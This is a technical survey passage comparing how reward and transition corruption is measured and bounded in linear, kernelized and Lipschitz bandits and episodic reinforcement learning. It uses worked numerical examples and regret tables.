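The learner is then doing ordinary regression on rescaled data, in which the deviation ε_t becomes ε_t/σ_t. A deviation of 0.5 counts as 0.5 when σ_t = 1 and as 5 when σ_t = 0.1. The same deviation therefore does more damage in a low-noise round, because the regression gives that round more weight.

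Suppose a learner estimates one number from 100 quiet readings with σ = 0.1 and 100 noisy ones with σ = 1. Weighting by 1/σ² gives each quiet reading a weight of 100 and each noisy one a weight of 1, for a total of 10,100. Changing one quiet reading by 1 then moves the weighted average by 0.0099, while the same change to a noisy reading moves it by 0.0001. Either change would move an unweighted average by 0.005. Weighting also reduces the standard error from 0.05 to 0.01, so changing one quiet reading by 1 shifts the weighted estimate by about one standard error.

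One could measure corruption relative to the noise, as Σ_t |ε_t(a_t)|/σ_t. When σ is the same in every round, this would not change the regret bound. Dividing all rewards by σ gives a problem with unit noise, corruption level C/σ and regret of order d√T + dC/σ. Multiplying that regret by σ to return to the original units gives dσ√T + dC, in which the corruption term does not depend on σ.

Varying noise is harder because the estimator has to keep corruption in low-noise rounds from being overcounted. If the learner applied the unit-noise bound to the rescaled rewards, it would have to multiply back by the largest σ_t. If the largest σ_t is 1, an attacker could then make each unit of corruption count ten times by concentrating on rounds with σ_t = 0.1.

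Kim, Lee and Yun (2026), in *A Jointly Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Heteroskedastic Generalized Linear Bandits*, do so by capping the total weight of an observation. For linear rewards with Gaussian noise, their rule amounts to

total weight in round t = min{1/σ_t², α/u_t(a_t)}.

Here u_t uses the matrix built from these total weights. If σ_t = 1 in every round, this is the formula from He and colleagues. For example, with d = 16 and C = 4, α is about √16/4 = 1. If the uncertainty about an action is 0.05, the cap is 20. The cap lowers the weight of a reward with σ_t = 0.1 from 100 to 20, while a reward with σ_t = 1 keeps its weight of 1.

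A false reward shifts the estimate by at most its total weight times u_t(a_t)·|ε_t(a_t)|, which the cap limits to α·|ε_t(a_t)|. The noise level has cancelled, and the sum over rounds is αC, with C the ordinary chosen-action total. For linear rewards their regret bound is of order

d·√(Σ_t σ_t²) + dC,

plus a term of order d² times the largest σ_t².

Low noise reduces only the first term of the bound, which doesn't depend on corruption. If σ_t is 0.1 in 90% of a million rounds and 1 in the rest, √(Σσ_t²) is about 330. With d = 10, the first term falls from 10,000 to 3,300, while a corruption level of 1,000 still adds 10,000. The corruption term is therefore the larger of the two once C exceeds about 330, rather than 1,000.

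### Is the weight part of the corruption level?

In their work on corrupted bandits with variable noise, Zhao and colleagues define the corruption level C as the sum of the largest alteration in each round. They don't divide the alterations by the noise, although their algorithm uses the noise variances and a weighted estimator. Both terms of their bound for unknown C are multiplied by C², so knowing that the noise is low helps little when C is large.

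*Corruption-Robust Variance-aware Algorithms for Generalized Linear Bandits under Heavy-tailed Rewards* (Yu, Baek and colleagues, 2025) gives a bound with an additive corruption term. *Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption* (Tani and Futami, 2026) reports this bound for linear rewards as d·√(Σσ_t²) + d·max{1, C}. Tani and Futami use the same model of corruption, where C is the plain sum of the absolute changes.

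Tani and Futami's own estimator shows how easily the weight could be mistaken for part of the definition. They divide each prediction error by a scale that is at least the noise level and at least

√C·κ^(−1/4)·√(u_t(a_t)),

where κ is d times a logarithm. The inverse square of this scale is √κ/(C·u_t(a_t)). That is the cap α/u_t(a_t) again, with α = √κ/C. The formula inflates the assumed noise for uncertain actions, but the attacker's budget does not change.

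*Catoni Contextual Bandits are Robust to Heavy-tailed Rewards* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses the same technique in a setting with no attacker, to handle rare, very large uncorrupted rewards. It divides squared errors by a quantity that depends on both the noise and the uncertainty about the action.

The lower bounds also give a reason to leave C unweighted. Kim and colleagues prove that for any fixed sequence of noise levels, even one the learner knows in advance, corruption can force regret of order dC once T is at least of order dC. As in the earlier lower bound of order dC, one of d actions is better than the rest, and the attacker hides this whenever the learner plays it. With Gaussian noise, the attacker does this by subtracting the gap in mean reward from the reward the learner would have seen.

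For d = 10, C = 1,000 and T = 1,000,000, the construction uses a gap of 0.0025. The observed rewards are the same for every action, so the learner can only guess. It plays the good action in about 100,000 rounds, averaged over which action is the good one. Hiding the good action uses an average of 250 of the attacker's budget of 1,000, and the learner's regret from the other 900,000 rounds is 2,250. More precise observations would not help the learner, because the attacker has removed the whole difference between the actions.

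A weighted sum can still be the right measure of an attacker's effort. Kim and colleagues mention click-through rates averaged over n_t page views, for which the noise variance is proportional to 1/n_t. Adding k fake clicks changes such an average by k/n_t, so a limit of F fake clicks limits Σ n_t·|c_t| to F, where c_t is the change to the average. With F = 1,000, C is at most 1 if every batch has 1,000 views, but it can be 100 if every batch has ten. The regret bound still takes C as its input, so the limit on fake clicks has to be converted to a limit on C first.

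Two extensions make the corruption term larger than dC. The first is heavy-tailed noise, in which even uncorrupted rewards take extreme values so often that their variance may be infinite. Tani and Futami assume only that the average of |noise|^(1+q) is finite for some q between 0 and 1. They use the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones, to limit how far any single reward can move the estimate. This multiplies their whole bound by T^((1−q)/(2(1+q))). The factor is 1 when the variance is finite (q = 1), but for q = ½ and a million rounds it is 10, which makes the corruption term 10dC. Because the factor grows with T when q is below 1, the corruption term is additive only in the finite-variance case.

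The second is a nonlinear reward. In a logistic model, the probability of a click is an S-shaped function of a·θ, and the corruption term in Kim and colleagues' bound has an extra factor κ, here the inverse of the function's smallest slope. κ is large when clicks can be very rare. Suppose one action has a click probability of 0.5 and another has 0.01. An attacker with C = 100 can erase all clicks on the second action for 2,500 rounds, since only about 25 are likely to occur. Kim and colleagues prove that their algorithm, started from θ̂ = 0 and with a standard choice of α, can keep playing the second action throughout this period. Its regret then exceeds 1,200 with a probability of at least 75%, even though there are only two actions. Kim and colleagues leave open whether another algorithm can avoid the factor κ.

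### The gap between √d·C∞ and d·C∞

In 2024 Liu and colleagues closed the gap between √d·C∞ and d·C∞ for fixed action sets but left it open for changing ones. The lower bound of order √d·C∞ also applies to changing sets, because a fixed set is a special case of a changing one. The best upper bound for changing sets is still d·C∞, which follows from He and colleagues' result.

The gap between dC∞ and √d·C∞ matters when attacks are uneven. In the earlier outage with d = 16, they are 800 and 200. If the errors are the same size in every round and for every action, C_sq equals C∞, so the √d·C_sq bound already has the smaller factor, √d rather than d.

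A better analysis of CW-OFUL cannot close the gap, because the algorithm is deterministic and the lower bound of order dC∞ for deterministic algorithms applies to it. Drawing actions from a G-optimal design worked for fixed action sets, but a design computed for one round's actions covers only the directions of those actions. The next round's actions may lie in other directions, and the learner cannot go back to collect the missing data.

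Not knowing C∞ makes the problem only slightly harder. He et al. point out that running copies of CW-OFUL under the model selection method of Wei et al. gives a regret bound of d√T + dC∞, again up to logarithmic factors, without requiring a limit on C∞ in advance.

The gap still appears to be open. *Corruption-Robust Sparse Linear Contextual Bandits with Knapsack Constraints* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites dC as the result for contextual bandits and √d·C∞ only for the fixed-parameter linear bandits of Liu and colleagues. It mentions no later improvement for changing action sets, but this is weak evidence that none exists, since the paper reviews earlier work while studying a different problem.

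## How to measure corruption of a smooth function with a kernel

The actions of a kernelized bandit form a continuous region, so the largest change over all actions becomes a supremum over the region, and C∞ = Σ_t sup_x |ε_t(x)|. An attack confined to a tiny area around one point adds as much to C∞ as an equally strong attack on the whole region. The function ε_t need not be continuous, so checking it on a grid of points gives only a lower bound on C∞.

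A kernel also spreads the effect of each false reward to neighbouring points. Suppose the learner has one observation, an attacker has raised it by 1, and the model's noise variance is 1. With a squared exponential kernel of length l, the estimate of f rises by 0.5 at the point itself, by 0.30 at distance l and by 0.07 at distance 2l. This attack adds 1 to C, however many estimates it distorts.

### How far corruption can move the estimate

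GP-UCB, the algorithm of Srinivas and colleagues, models f as a Gaussian process, a random function whose values at any two points have covariance k(x, x′). After t observations, its estimate of f and its uncertainty about f are

μ_t(x) = k_t(x)ᵀ(K_t + I)⁻¹y and u_t(x)² = k(x, x) − k_t(x)ᵀ(K_t + I)⁻¹k_t(x).

Here y is the vector of observed rewards, k_t(x) is the vector of kernel values between x and the points played, K_t is the matrix of kernel values between those points, and the model's noise variance is 1. In each round, GP-UCB plays the point x that maximizes μ_t(x) + β u_t(x).

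This learner can fail after a small attack. In an example from Bogunovic and colleagues (2020), an attacker with a budget of 3.5 lowers the rewards observed near the peak of f by a third of the peak's height. GP-UCB soon stops playing near the peak and keeps playing near a lower peak instead.

Their remedy for a known budget, robust GP-UCB, widens the confidence bound. The estimate is a weighted sum of the rewards, so corruption shifts it by k_t(x)ᵀ(K_t + I)⁻¹c, where c lists the changes to the rewards observed. As with linear rewards, this shift is at most u_t(x)·E, where E is the square root of the sum of squared changes. E is at most C, so the learner replaces β by β + C. Its regret in a round is then at most 2(β + C) times its uncertainty about the point played. These uncertainties sum to at most 2√(γ_T·T), so corruption adds at most

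4C√(γ_T·T)

to the regret. The clean part of the bound is of order γ_T·√T.

Replacing E by C makes the corruption term larger than necessary. If no change exceeds 1, then E is at most √C, and a learner can widen its bound by √C instead of C. Its corruption term is then 4√(C·γ_T·T), which for C = 100 is ten times smaller than with C. In terms of the squared total, the corruption term is of order √γ_T·C_sq. This is the kernelized version of the √d·C_sq term from regression in linear contextual bandits.

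### Which total the 2020 and 2022 papers use

In their 2022 paper, Bogunovic and colleagues say that they follow the adversary from the 2020 paper, but the two definitions differ. The 2022 attacker sees the point x_t before choosing a number c_t, and the budget limits C = Σ|c_t|. The 2020 attacker knows the probabilities from which the learner will draw x_t, but not the result of the draw. It chooses a whole function each round, and the budget limits C∞, the sum of these functions' maxima. Liu and colleagues are therefore right to list the 2020 paper under the worst-action total.

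The difference between C∞ and the chosen-action total C doesn't affect robust GP-UCB, because an attacker can reduce C∞ to C against any learner that makes no random choices. The proof of the 2020 bound also uses only the changes at the points played, so the bound holds for C too.

The other algorithms in the 2020 paper do rely on C∞. Without an attack, Fast-Slow GP-UCB has the same guarantee as GP-UCB up to constants, and it also tolerates attacks with a known budget. It runs two copies of the learner and uses the slow copy with probability 1/C∞ in each round. An attacker who chooses the corruption before this draw places at most one unit of it in the slow copy's data on average, so the slow copy needs only a small allowance for corruption. The fast copy never plays a point that the slow copy has ruled out. But an attacker who sees x_t can often tell which copy chose it and save the whole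 budget for the slow copy's rounds.

Bogunovic and colleagues extend this idea to an unknown C∞ by running about log₂ T copies. For C∞ of at least 1, the regret is then of order C∞·γ_T·√T, up to logarithmic factors.

Kirschner and Krause (2021), cited in the 2022 paper by Bogunovic and colleagues, study attackers who must shift all rewards in a round by the same amount. Their algorithm learns from comparisons between points, so if a constant bounds the shift in each round, regret stays sublinear even when the total corruption grows in proportion to T.

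### Making the corruption term additive

The 2022 algorithm, Robust GP Phased Elimination (RGP-PE), adapts phased elimination to kernels. It plans each epoch without using rewards, by repeatedly selecting the point with the largest uncertainty. It updates the uncertainties only after the determinant of I + K has grown by a fixed factor, such as e, since the last update. Between updates it selects the same point, so an epoch contains at most 2γ_T different points.

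The learner then plays each selected point at least l/(2γ_T) times, where l is the planned length of the epoch. It eliminates points as in the linear case, using only the rewards from this epoch. For finite sets of points, and under mild conditions for continuous regions, Bogunovic and colleagues prove a regret bound of order

√(γ_T·T) + C·γ_T^(3/2),

up to logarithmic factors. The algorithm needs C as an input.

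The estimator's protection against corruption comes from planning the epoch so that no remaining point has a large uncertainty. The paper presents the estimator as a special robust one because it averages all rewards from the same point before the regression, but this averaging does not change the estimate. The regression gives equal weight to repeated observations of a point, so replacing each reward with the average for that point leaves the weighted sum the same.

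The power 3/2 appears to come from the proof rather than the algorithm. The proof bounds the error in each point's average reward by C·2γ_T/l, and this same step caused the extra √d in the paper's linear bound. But a false reward at x′ has weight at most u(x)·u(x′) in the estimate for x, and another lemma in the paper shows that the uncertainties u(x) and u(x′) are both at most of order √(γ_T/l) at the end of the epoch. The total shift in the estimate is therefore at most of order C·γ_T/l. Using this limit in the elimination rule would reduce the corruption term to C·γ_T, up to logarithms.

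For a linear kernel, γ_T is of order d up to logarithmic factors, so this matches the improvement from d^(3/2)·C to dC in the linear case.

### How much of this regret is unavoidable

Cai and Scarlett (2020), in *On Lower Bounds for Standard and Robust Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, prove lower bounds for deterministic learners, even without noise. With C∞ as the budget, the regret is at least of order C∞·(log T)^(d/2) for the squared exponential kernel and

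C∞^(ν/(d+ν))·T^(d/(d+ν))

for the Matérn kernel, where d is the dimension of the region and ν the smoothness. For these learners, the same bounds hold with C in place of C∞.

To derive the Matérn rate, suppose f is zero except for one small bump of height h, which the attacker tries to hide. A bump of this height and bounded RKHS norm can sit in about (1/h)^(d/ν) separate places. Whenever the learner plays on the bump, the attacker can make the reward look like zero with corruption of at most h. The learner therefore has to play about C/h times in each place to be sure of exhausting the attacker's corruption budget C.

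For ν = 5/2, d = 5, C = 1,000 and T = 1,000,000, bumps of height 0.1 fit into about 100 places. The learner needs 10,000 plays in each place to exhaust the attacker's budget, or a million in total, so it loses about 0.1 in most rounds and its regret is of order 100,000. Choosing points at random does not help the learner if the attacker can see the point played before changing the reward.

This lower bound also shows that 1 is the smallest possible power of γ_T in the corruption term C·γ_T, if the upper bound is to cover all Matérn kernels and keep the clean term √(γ_T·T). For the Matérn kernel, γ_T is about T^(d/(2ν+d)). When C = T^(ν/(2ν+d)), the lower bound, the clean term and the corruption term all equal T^((ν+d)/(2ν+d)). With a smaller power of γ_T, the upper bound would be below the lower bound for slightly larger C.

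For the squared exponential kernel, γ_T is about (log T)^d, ignoring logarithmic factors whose power does not depend on d. Bogunovic and colleagues call their bound near-optimal for this kernel because it exceeds the lower bound only by powers of log T. These powers are substantial in practice. With d = 2 and a million rounds, each unit of C adds about 14 to the lower bound, 191 to a bound with a C·γ_T term, and 2,637 to their published bound.

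### When the additive bound is smaller

The additive term C·γ_T^(3/2) is smaller than the multiplicative term C√(γ_T·T) when γ_T is below √T. For the Matérn kernel, this means

d/(2ν + d) < ½, or d < 2ν.

The table shows the corruption terms for ν = 5/2, C = 10 and T = 1,000,000, without constants and logarithms. Expected rewards lie between 0 and 1 and no change exceeds 1.

| Dimension d | γ_T | C√(γ_T·T), 2020 | √(C·γ_T·T), using E | C·γ_T^(3/2), 2022 | C·γ_T |
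|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 31,623 | 10,000 | 316 | 100 |
| 3 | 178 | 133,352 | 42,170 | 23,714 | 1,778 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 316,228 | 100,000 | 316,228 | 10,000 |
| 7 | 3,162 | 562,341 | 177,828 | vacuous | 31,623 |

The two published corruption terms are equal at d = 5, and the 2020 term is smaller at d = 7. But the 2020 bound also has the clean term γ_T·√T, which reaches a million at d = 5, so the bound is already vacuous in the dimensions where its corruption term is smaller.

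The term that uses E grows only as √C, so it becomes smaller than the additive term once C exceeds T/γ_T². This threshold is 10,000 for d = 1 and about 32 for d = 3.

For the squared exponential kernel, the additive term is always smaller for large enough T, but T may need to be very large. With d = 3, (log T)^d stays above √T until about 24 million rounds.

Constants delay the advantage further. With the growth factor set to e, as the paper suggests, the regret bound in its proof increases by about 4,700·γ_T^(3/2) per unit of C at a million rounds. For ν = 5/2 and d = 1, taking γ_T as exactly 10, this is about 150,000, compared with about 12,600 for robust GP-UCB. The additive term becomes smaller than robust GP-UCB's term only after about seven billion rounds.

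Bogunovic and colleagues tested GP-UCB, Robust GP-UCB and RGP-PE on a synthetic function and a simulated task of pushing an object with a robot. They used 50,000 rounds, 100 possible points and corruption budgets of 50 and 100. GP-UCB, which has no protection against corruption, had linear regret under four of five attacks on the synthetic function and two of five on the robot task. Both robust algorithms withstood all the attacks, except in two trials where RGP-PE ended with a slightly suboptimal point. Robust GP-UCB generally had lower regret than RGP-PE, despite its weaker guarantee. Both robust algorithms used much narrower confidence bounds than the theorems require, so the theorems do not cover these runs.

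### Slightly wrong models and smooth attacks

A kernel model can also be wrong without an attacker, because f may not belong to the kernel's function space. If f is within ρ of a function in that space, then C, C∞ and C_sq are all at most ρT. Using E in robust GP-UCB gives a misspecification term of order √γ_T·ρT. With ρ = 0.001, a million rounds and γ_T = 10, this term is 3,162, while the published additive term is 31,623 and the multiplicative term C√(γ_T·T) is vacuous.

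An appendix to the 2022 paper by Bogunovic and colleagues introduces such an error on purpose. It approximates f by a combination of N fixed functions, with an error of at most ρ, and treats the result as a linear bandit in N dimensions. The regret is of order

√N·ρT + √(NT) + N^(3/2)·C,

up to logarithms. The uniform total ρT is multiplied by only √N, while the attacker's budget is multiplied by N^(3/2). A smaller ρ requires more functions: N is of order ρ^(−d/ν) for the Matérn kernel. With ν = 5/2, d = 2 and ρ = 0.001, N is about 251, whereas γ_T is about 52 at a million rounds. This method therefore gives weaker bounds for Matérn kernels than RGP-PE does.

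If the corruption is itself a smooth function chosen before the learner draws its action, an algorithm for changing rewards can treat it as part of the reward. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Adversarial Kernelized Bandits* (2026) shows that a kernelized version of Exp3, a standard algorithm of this kind, has nearly optimal regret. *Near-Optimal Regret in Adversarial Kernel Bandits* (2026) gives a bound in terms of an effective dimension, which is at most of order γ_T. For common kernels, the rates from this bound match the best ones for a fixed f. As in the linear case, measuring regret on the true rewards instead of the corrupted ones adds at most 2C∞, with no factor of γ_T. This argument requires f + ε_t to satisfy the norm limit in every round, which excludes sharp local attacks.

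### Counting outliers instead of adding them up

*Robust Bayesian Optimisation with Unbounded Corruptions* (Ezzerg, Bogunovic and Knoblauch, 2025) limits the number of corrupted observations and allows each change to be infinitely large. It doesn't limit the sum of the changes, because one broken sensor reading can exhaust any such budget.

The method gives full weight to a reward within a distance L of a reference value and less weight to a reward farther away. If the scale parameter is 1, a reward at distance L + 10 is treated as if its noise variance were 101 times as large. Corrupting n observations then shifts the estimate by at most a constant times √n times the uncertainty computed from the uncorrupted data. Here √n plays the role that E plays for bounded changes.

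With a fixed reference value of zero, regret over T rounds stays sublinear for up to order T^(1/4) corrupted observations. If the learner updates the reference value during the run, an attacker can try to manipulate it, and the proven limit falls to order T^(1/7). For a million rounds, these limits are about 32 and 7 observations, ignoring constants. In experiments, the algorithms also withstood order T^(1/3) corrupted observations, or about 100.

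The objection holds for algorithms that use rewards as reported, but clipping the rewards also removes it. The version with a fixed reference value already requires limits on |f| and on the noise, which together give L. If a learner clips all rewards to the range from −L to L, n corrupted observations add at most 2Ln to C. For a Matérn kernel with ν = 5/2 and d = 1, the additive bound of RGP-PE then stays sublinear if n grows more slowly than T^(3/4). This threshold is about 32,000 for a million rounds, though the bound still has large constants.

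### Lipschitz bandits

In a Lipschitz bandit, the only assumption about the reward function is that its slope is limited. *Robust Lipschitz Bandits to Adversarial Corruptions* (Kang, Hsieh and Lee, 2023) studies this setting under both the chosen-action and the worst-action total corruption.

The hidden bump shows how much the two totals can differ here. On the interval from 0 to 1, with slopes of at most 2, a bump of height 0.01 fits into 100 separate places. An attacker who sees each point before changing its reward can hide the bump for about a million rounds with C = 100, because a learner that searches evenly plays where the bump is only about 10,000 times, and hiding it takes at most 0.01 of corruption each time. The regret is of order 10,000, or √(CT). In d dimensions, the same argument gives regret of order C^(1/(d+1))·T^(d/(d+1)), the Matérn rate with ν = 1.

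An attacker who commits before a random draw has to lower the whole bump in every round, so the worst-action total C∞ is 10,000. The regret is then about equal to C∞, so the same example gives a regret lower bound of only order C∞.

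## How to measure corrupted rewards and transitions in one episode

In an episode of a Markov decision process, an attacker can change the reward and the distribution of the next state at each of the H steps. To add up these changes over T episodes, we first have to combine them into one number per episode or one per step.

Most of this section uses a single small change. In some state s, action a leads to an ordinary state with probability 0.99 and to a breakdown with probability 0.01. An attacker makes a breakdown twice as likely, so the probabilities become 0.98 and 0.02. Rewards stay the same, and H = 10. The measures in use give this change very different sizes:

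| Measure | Size of the change |
|---|---|
| Total variation distance | 0.01 |
| Bellman difference at the visited pair | 0.01 |
| Summed absolute difference | 0.02 |
| Bellman difference times H | 0.1 |
| Density ratio | 1 |
| Count of corrupted episodes | 1 |

### Counting corrupted episodes

*Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning* (Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2019) sets c_t = 1 if the attacker corrupts episode t and 0 otherwise, so C is the number of corrupted episodes. The attacker decides whether to corrupt an episode before it starts, knowing the probabilities with which the learner will pick its policy. It can then replace the entire MDP, with different rewards and transitions at every step. *On Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Corruption and Its Application to Block MDP* (2021) also uses the number of corrupted episodes.

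Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Policy Gradient against Strong Data Corruption*, limit the corrupted episodes to a fraction ε of the total. At each step, their attacker acts after the environment returns a reward and next state. It sees both, along with the learner's state and action, and can replace the reward with any number and the next state with any state. One of their examples is a chatbot talking to a malicious user, who controls everything that happens in that conversation. Counting corrupted episodes fits this case well, because nothing limits the damage within each one.

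As in a bandit, counting corrupted episodes is a poor way to measure small, widespread errors. An episode adds 1 to the count whether the corruption doubles the risk of a breakdown or replaces every reward and transition.

### Adding up the changes at each step

Chen, Du and Jamieson (2021), in *Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, replace the count with two amounts per episode:

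reward amount = Σ_h sup_{s,a} |R_{t,h}(s,a) − R(s,a)|

transition amount = Σ_h sup_{s,a} Σ_s′ |p_{t,h}(s′|s,a) − p(s′|s,a)|

Here R(s,a) is the true expected reward of one step, scaled so that an episode's rewards sum to at most H, and R_{t,h} and p_{t,h} are the corrupted rewards and transitions at step h of episode t. All episodes start in the same state, so the supremum at the first step is over actions only. Chen and colleagues measure reward and transition corruption separately because corrupted transitions are the main difficulty in this problem. They write the total reward corruption as Cʳ and the total transition corruption as Cᵖ. Wei and colleagues use Cʳ for the squared total instead.

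The inner sum in the transition amount is twice the total variation distance between the true and corrupted distributions. The sum is 0.02 in the example and reaches its maximum of 2 when the two distributions have no outcome in common. If the attacker makes the same change at all ten steps, the transition amount is 0.2.

Jin, Rouyer and colleagues (2023), in *No-Regret Online Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Losses and Transitions*, use the same sum for transitions but do not assume that a true kernel exists. They compare the kernels p_t with whichever fixed kernel p′ makes the total smallest:

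Cᴾ = min_p′ Σ_t Σ_h max_{s,a} Σ_s′ |p_t(s′|s,a) − p′(s′|s,a)|,

where the maximum at step h covers the states that can occur at that step. Suppose the environment uses kernel A in 4,000 episodes and kernel B in 6,000, and the two differ by 0.02 at one step. The minimum is at p′ = B, which gives Cᴾ = 4,000 × 0.02 = 80. If A is the true kernel and B the attacker's, the transition total of Chen and colleagues is 120. Cᴾ can therefore be smaller than the amount an attacker actually changed. It also leaves out changes to rewards, because Jin and colleagues compute regret on the altered MDPs.

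Jin and colleagues show that, for any policy, the probability of visiting a given state changes by at most the episode's share of Cᴾ. This bound can be halved, because each step adds at most the total variation distance between the kernels to the change in the distribution over states. In the example, a change at one step therefore alters the probability of reaching any state by at most 0.01.

The factor of 2 is easy to miss when comparing papers. *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses* (Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and Mansour, 2026) describes Cᴾ as a total variation budget, but the formula of Jin and colleagues sums absolute differences without halving them.

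### One scale for rewards and transitions

Wei and colleagues measure both kinds of change by their effect on the Bellman operator. Let 𝒯 be the operator of the true MDP and 𝒯_t that of the corrupted one. The corruption in episode t is

c_t = H · sup_{s,a} sup_V |(𝒯V)(s,a) − (𝒯_tV)(s,a)|,

where V runs over all functions that assign each state a number between 0 and 1. Rewards lie between 0 and 1/H per step, as in Wei and colleagues' other definitions.

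When only the transitions change, the supremum over V equals the total variation distance. For a fixed s and a, the difference is

|Σ_s′ (p_t(s′|s,a) − p(s′|s,a)) · V(s′)|.

Let G be the set of next states that the attacker has made more likely. Since V lies between 0 and 1, the sum inside the bars is largest when V is 1 on G and 0 elsewhere, and it then equals the total probability that G has gained. Both distributions add up to 1, so the states outside G have lost the same amount. The gain is therefore half the sum of all absolute differences, which is the total variation distance. The sum is smallest when the 0s and 1s in V are swapped, and it then equals minus the same number, so its largest absolute value is also the total variation distance. In the example, the difference is largest when V is 1 for a breakdown and 0 for the ordinary state, and it equals 0.02 − 0.01 = 0.01.

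A change in reward fits into the same formula. As V varies, the transition part takes every value from −TV to TV, where TV is the total variation distance. Adding a reward change σ_t − σ makes the largest absolute value |σ_t − σ| + TV, so

c_t = H · max_{s,a} [ |σ_t(s,a) − σ(s,a)| + TV(s,a) ].

On the more common scale, where each step's reward R lies between 0 and 1, this is the maximum of |R_t − R| + H·TV. With H = 10, shifting a tenth of the probability to other states counts as much as changing a reward from 0 to 1. The two are comparable because a wrong next state can make the learner lose the reward from the rest of the episode, which can total up to 10.

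The maximum is taken over a single sum, so a reward change at one state-action pair and a transition change at another are not added together. Chen and colleagues' two amounts would include both changes.

Wei and colleagues use 2H as an upper limit on c_t. The combined formula gives a smaller upper limit of H + 1, because a reward can change by at most 1/H and TV is at most 1.

### Why the Bellman difference is multiplied by H

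The factor H makes c_t a limit on how much the attack can change the value of any policy. Let V_h be the true value of a policy from step h onwards and V_{t,h} its value in the corrupted MDP. If the policy plays a in state s, then

V_h(s) − V_{t,h}(s) = (𝒯V_{h+1} − 𝒯_tV_{h+1})(s,a) + Σ_s′ p_t(s′|s,a) · [V_{h+1}(s′) − V_{t,h+1}(s′)].

The first part is at most c_t/H in absolute value, by the definition of c_t. The second part is the average difference at the next step. Both values are zero after step H, so as we work backwards through the episode, the absolute difference grows by at most c_t/H per step and c_t in total.

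The corruption can also be viewed as the work of an attacker who tampers with individual transitions. The attacker sees the true next state and, if it is the ordinary state, changes it to a breakdown with probability 1/99. A breakdown then happens with probability 0.01 + 0.99/99 = 0.02, as in the example. The attacker replaces 1% of the next states on average, which equals the total variation distance. It cannot replace fewer, because the probability of a breakdown has to rise by 0.01.

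If the learner faces such a transition at each of ten steps, the attacker replaces at least one next state with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.096, just below the c_t of 0.1. Over 10,000 episodes, the attacker interferes in about 956, so the count of Zhang and colleagues would be about 956. If the attacker produces the same effect by changing the kernel at the start of each episode, the 2019 count of Lykouris and colleagues is 10,000.

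### Counting changes only where the learner goes

The supremum over s and a includes pairs that the learner never visits. Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2022), in *Corruption-Robust Algorithms with Uncertainty Weighting for Nonlinear Contextual Bandits*, instead evaluate the Bellman difference at the state s_{t,h} and action a_{t,h} that occur at step h of episode t:

ζ_{t,h} = sup_V |(𝒯_tV − 𝒯V)(s_{t,h}, a_{t,h})|, with Σ_t ζ_{t,h} ≤ ζ for every step h.

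By the argument above, ζ_{t,h} is the reward change plus the total variation distance at the visited state-action pair. The rewards in an episode sum to at most 1. In the example, ζ_{t,h} is 0.01 if the learner plays a in s at step h, and 0 otherwise.

This corresponds to the chosen-action total in a bandit, and c_t corresponds to the worst-action total. As in a bandit, the visited total depends on the learner as well as on the attack. Suppose the altered action is available in every episode, but the learner reaches it in only 200 of 10,000 episodes, each time at the same step. The visited total is 200 × 0.01 = 2, while the c_t add up to 1,000.

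Ye and colleagues first require the limit ζ to hold for every sequence of states and actions. Read literally, this brings back the supremum, because some sequence visits the worst state-action pair in every episode. In a footnote, they relax the requirement so that the limit needs to hold only for the sequence the algorithm produces, provided that regret is defined on the uncorrupted MDP.

The reference operator in this definition must also map every value function to a function the learner's model can represent. If the true operator doesn't do this, the gap between it and the reference operator counts as corruption even when nobody attacks. The definition therefore covers misspecified models, as the uniform total does for bandits, but without requiring the error to be the same size everywhere.

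### Density ratios

In *Towards Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Corruption*, Ye, He and colleagues (2024) assume that rewards are known and uncorrupted, and measure changes to transitions by a ratio of probabilities:

c_{t,h} = sup_s′ |p_t(s′|s_{t,h}, a_{t,h}) / p(s′|s_{t,h}, a_{t,h}) − 1|.

The supremum is over the next states that are possible under p, and at each step h the sum of c_{t,h} over episodes is at most C. In the example, the ratio is 0.02/0.01 = 2 for the breakdown and differs from 1 by only about 0.01 for the ordinary state, so c_{t,h} = 1.

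The density-ratio measure is always at least twice the total variation distance. If every ratio is within c of 1, each probability changes by at most c times its true value. These changes sum to at most c, so the total variation distance, which is half their sum, is at most c/2. The measure is exactly twice the distance when the probabilities move from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.49, 0.51), with a ratio measure of 0.02 and a distance of 0.01. The breakdown example has the same distance, but its ratio measure is 50 times larger because the attacker changed the probability of a rare event.

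The ratio suits the learner in the 2024 paper because that learner searches for the transition model with the highest likelihood, rather than estimating values by regression, and likelihood comparisons depend on ratios of probabilities. For example, suppose a candidate model wrongly gives a breakdown a probability of 0.02. Each observation changes the candidate's log-likelihood relative to the true model's by an average of -0.0031 on true data and +0.0039 on the corrupted data, a shift of 0.0070.

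Ye and colleagues' weighting method needs a bound on this shift that is proportional to the size of the corruption times the distance between the candidate and the truth. With the density ratio, this product is 1 × 0.01 = 0.01, which is large enough. If we used total variation to measure the corruption, the product would be 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, far below the actual shift.

The drawback is a strong restriction on the attacker. The true and corrupted distributions must have the same possible outcomes, so the attacker can't send the learner to a state that was impossible before. Read literally, the condition also stops the attacker from making a possible outcome impossible, although the formula would give that change a size of only 1. The attacker of Zhang and colleagues can substitute any next state, so it does not fit this model.

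Continuous states make the measure even more restrictive. Suppose a robot's next position has a normal distribution, and an attacker moves its mean by 1% of a standard deviation. The total variation distance is only about 0.004, but the ratio of the two densities grows without limit in the tail, so c_{t,h} is infinite.

### Where the number of steps enters

Papers differ in how they account for the length of an episode. The next table compares an attacker who makes the breakdown change only at the first step with one who makes it at all ten steps. In both cases, the learner faces the altered transition at every step where the attacker has changed it.

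| Measure | First step only | All ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| Summed absolute difference | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| Bellman difference times H | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Visited Bellman difference, largest at any step | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Density ratio, largest at any step | 1 | 1 |
| Count of corrupted episodes | 1 | 1 |
| Upper limit on the change in value | 0.009 | 0.045 |

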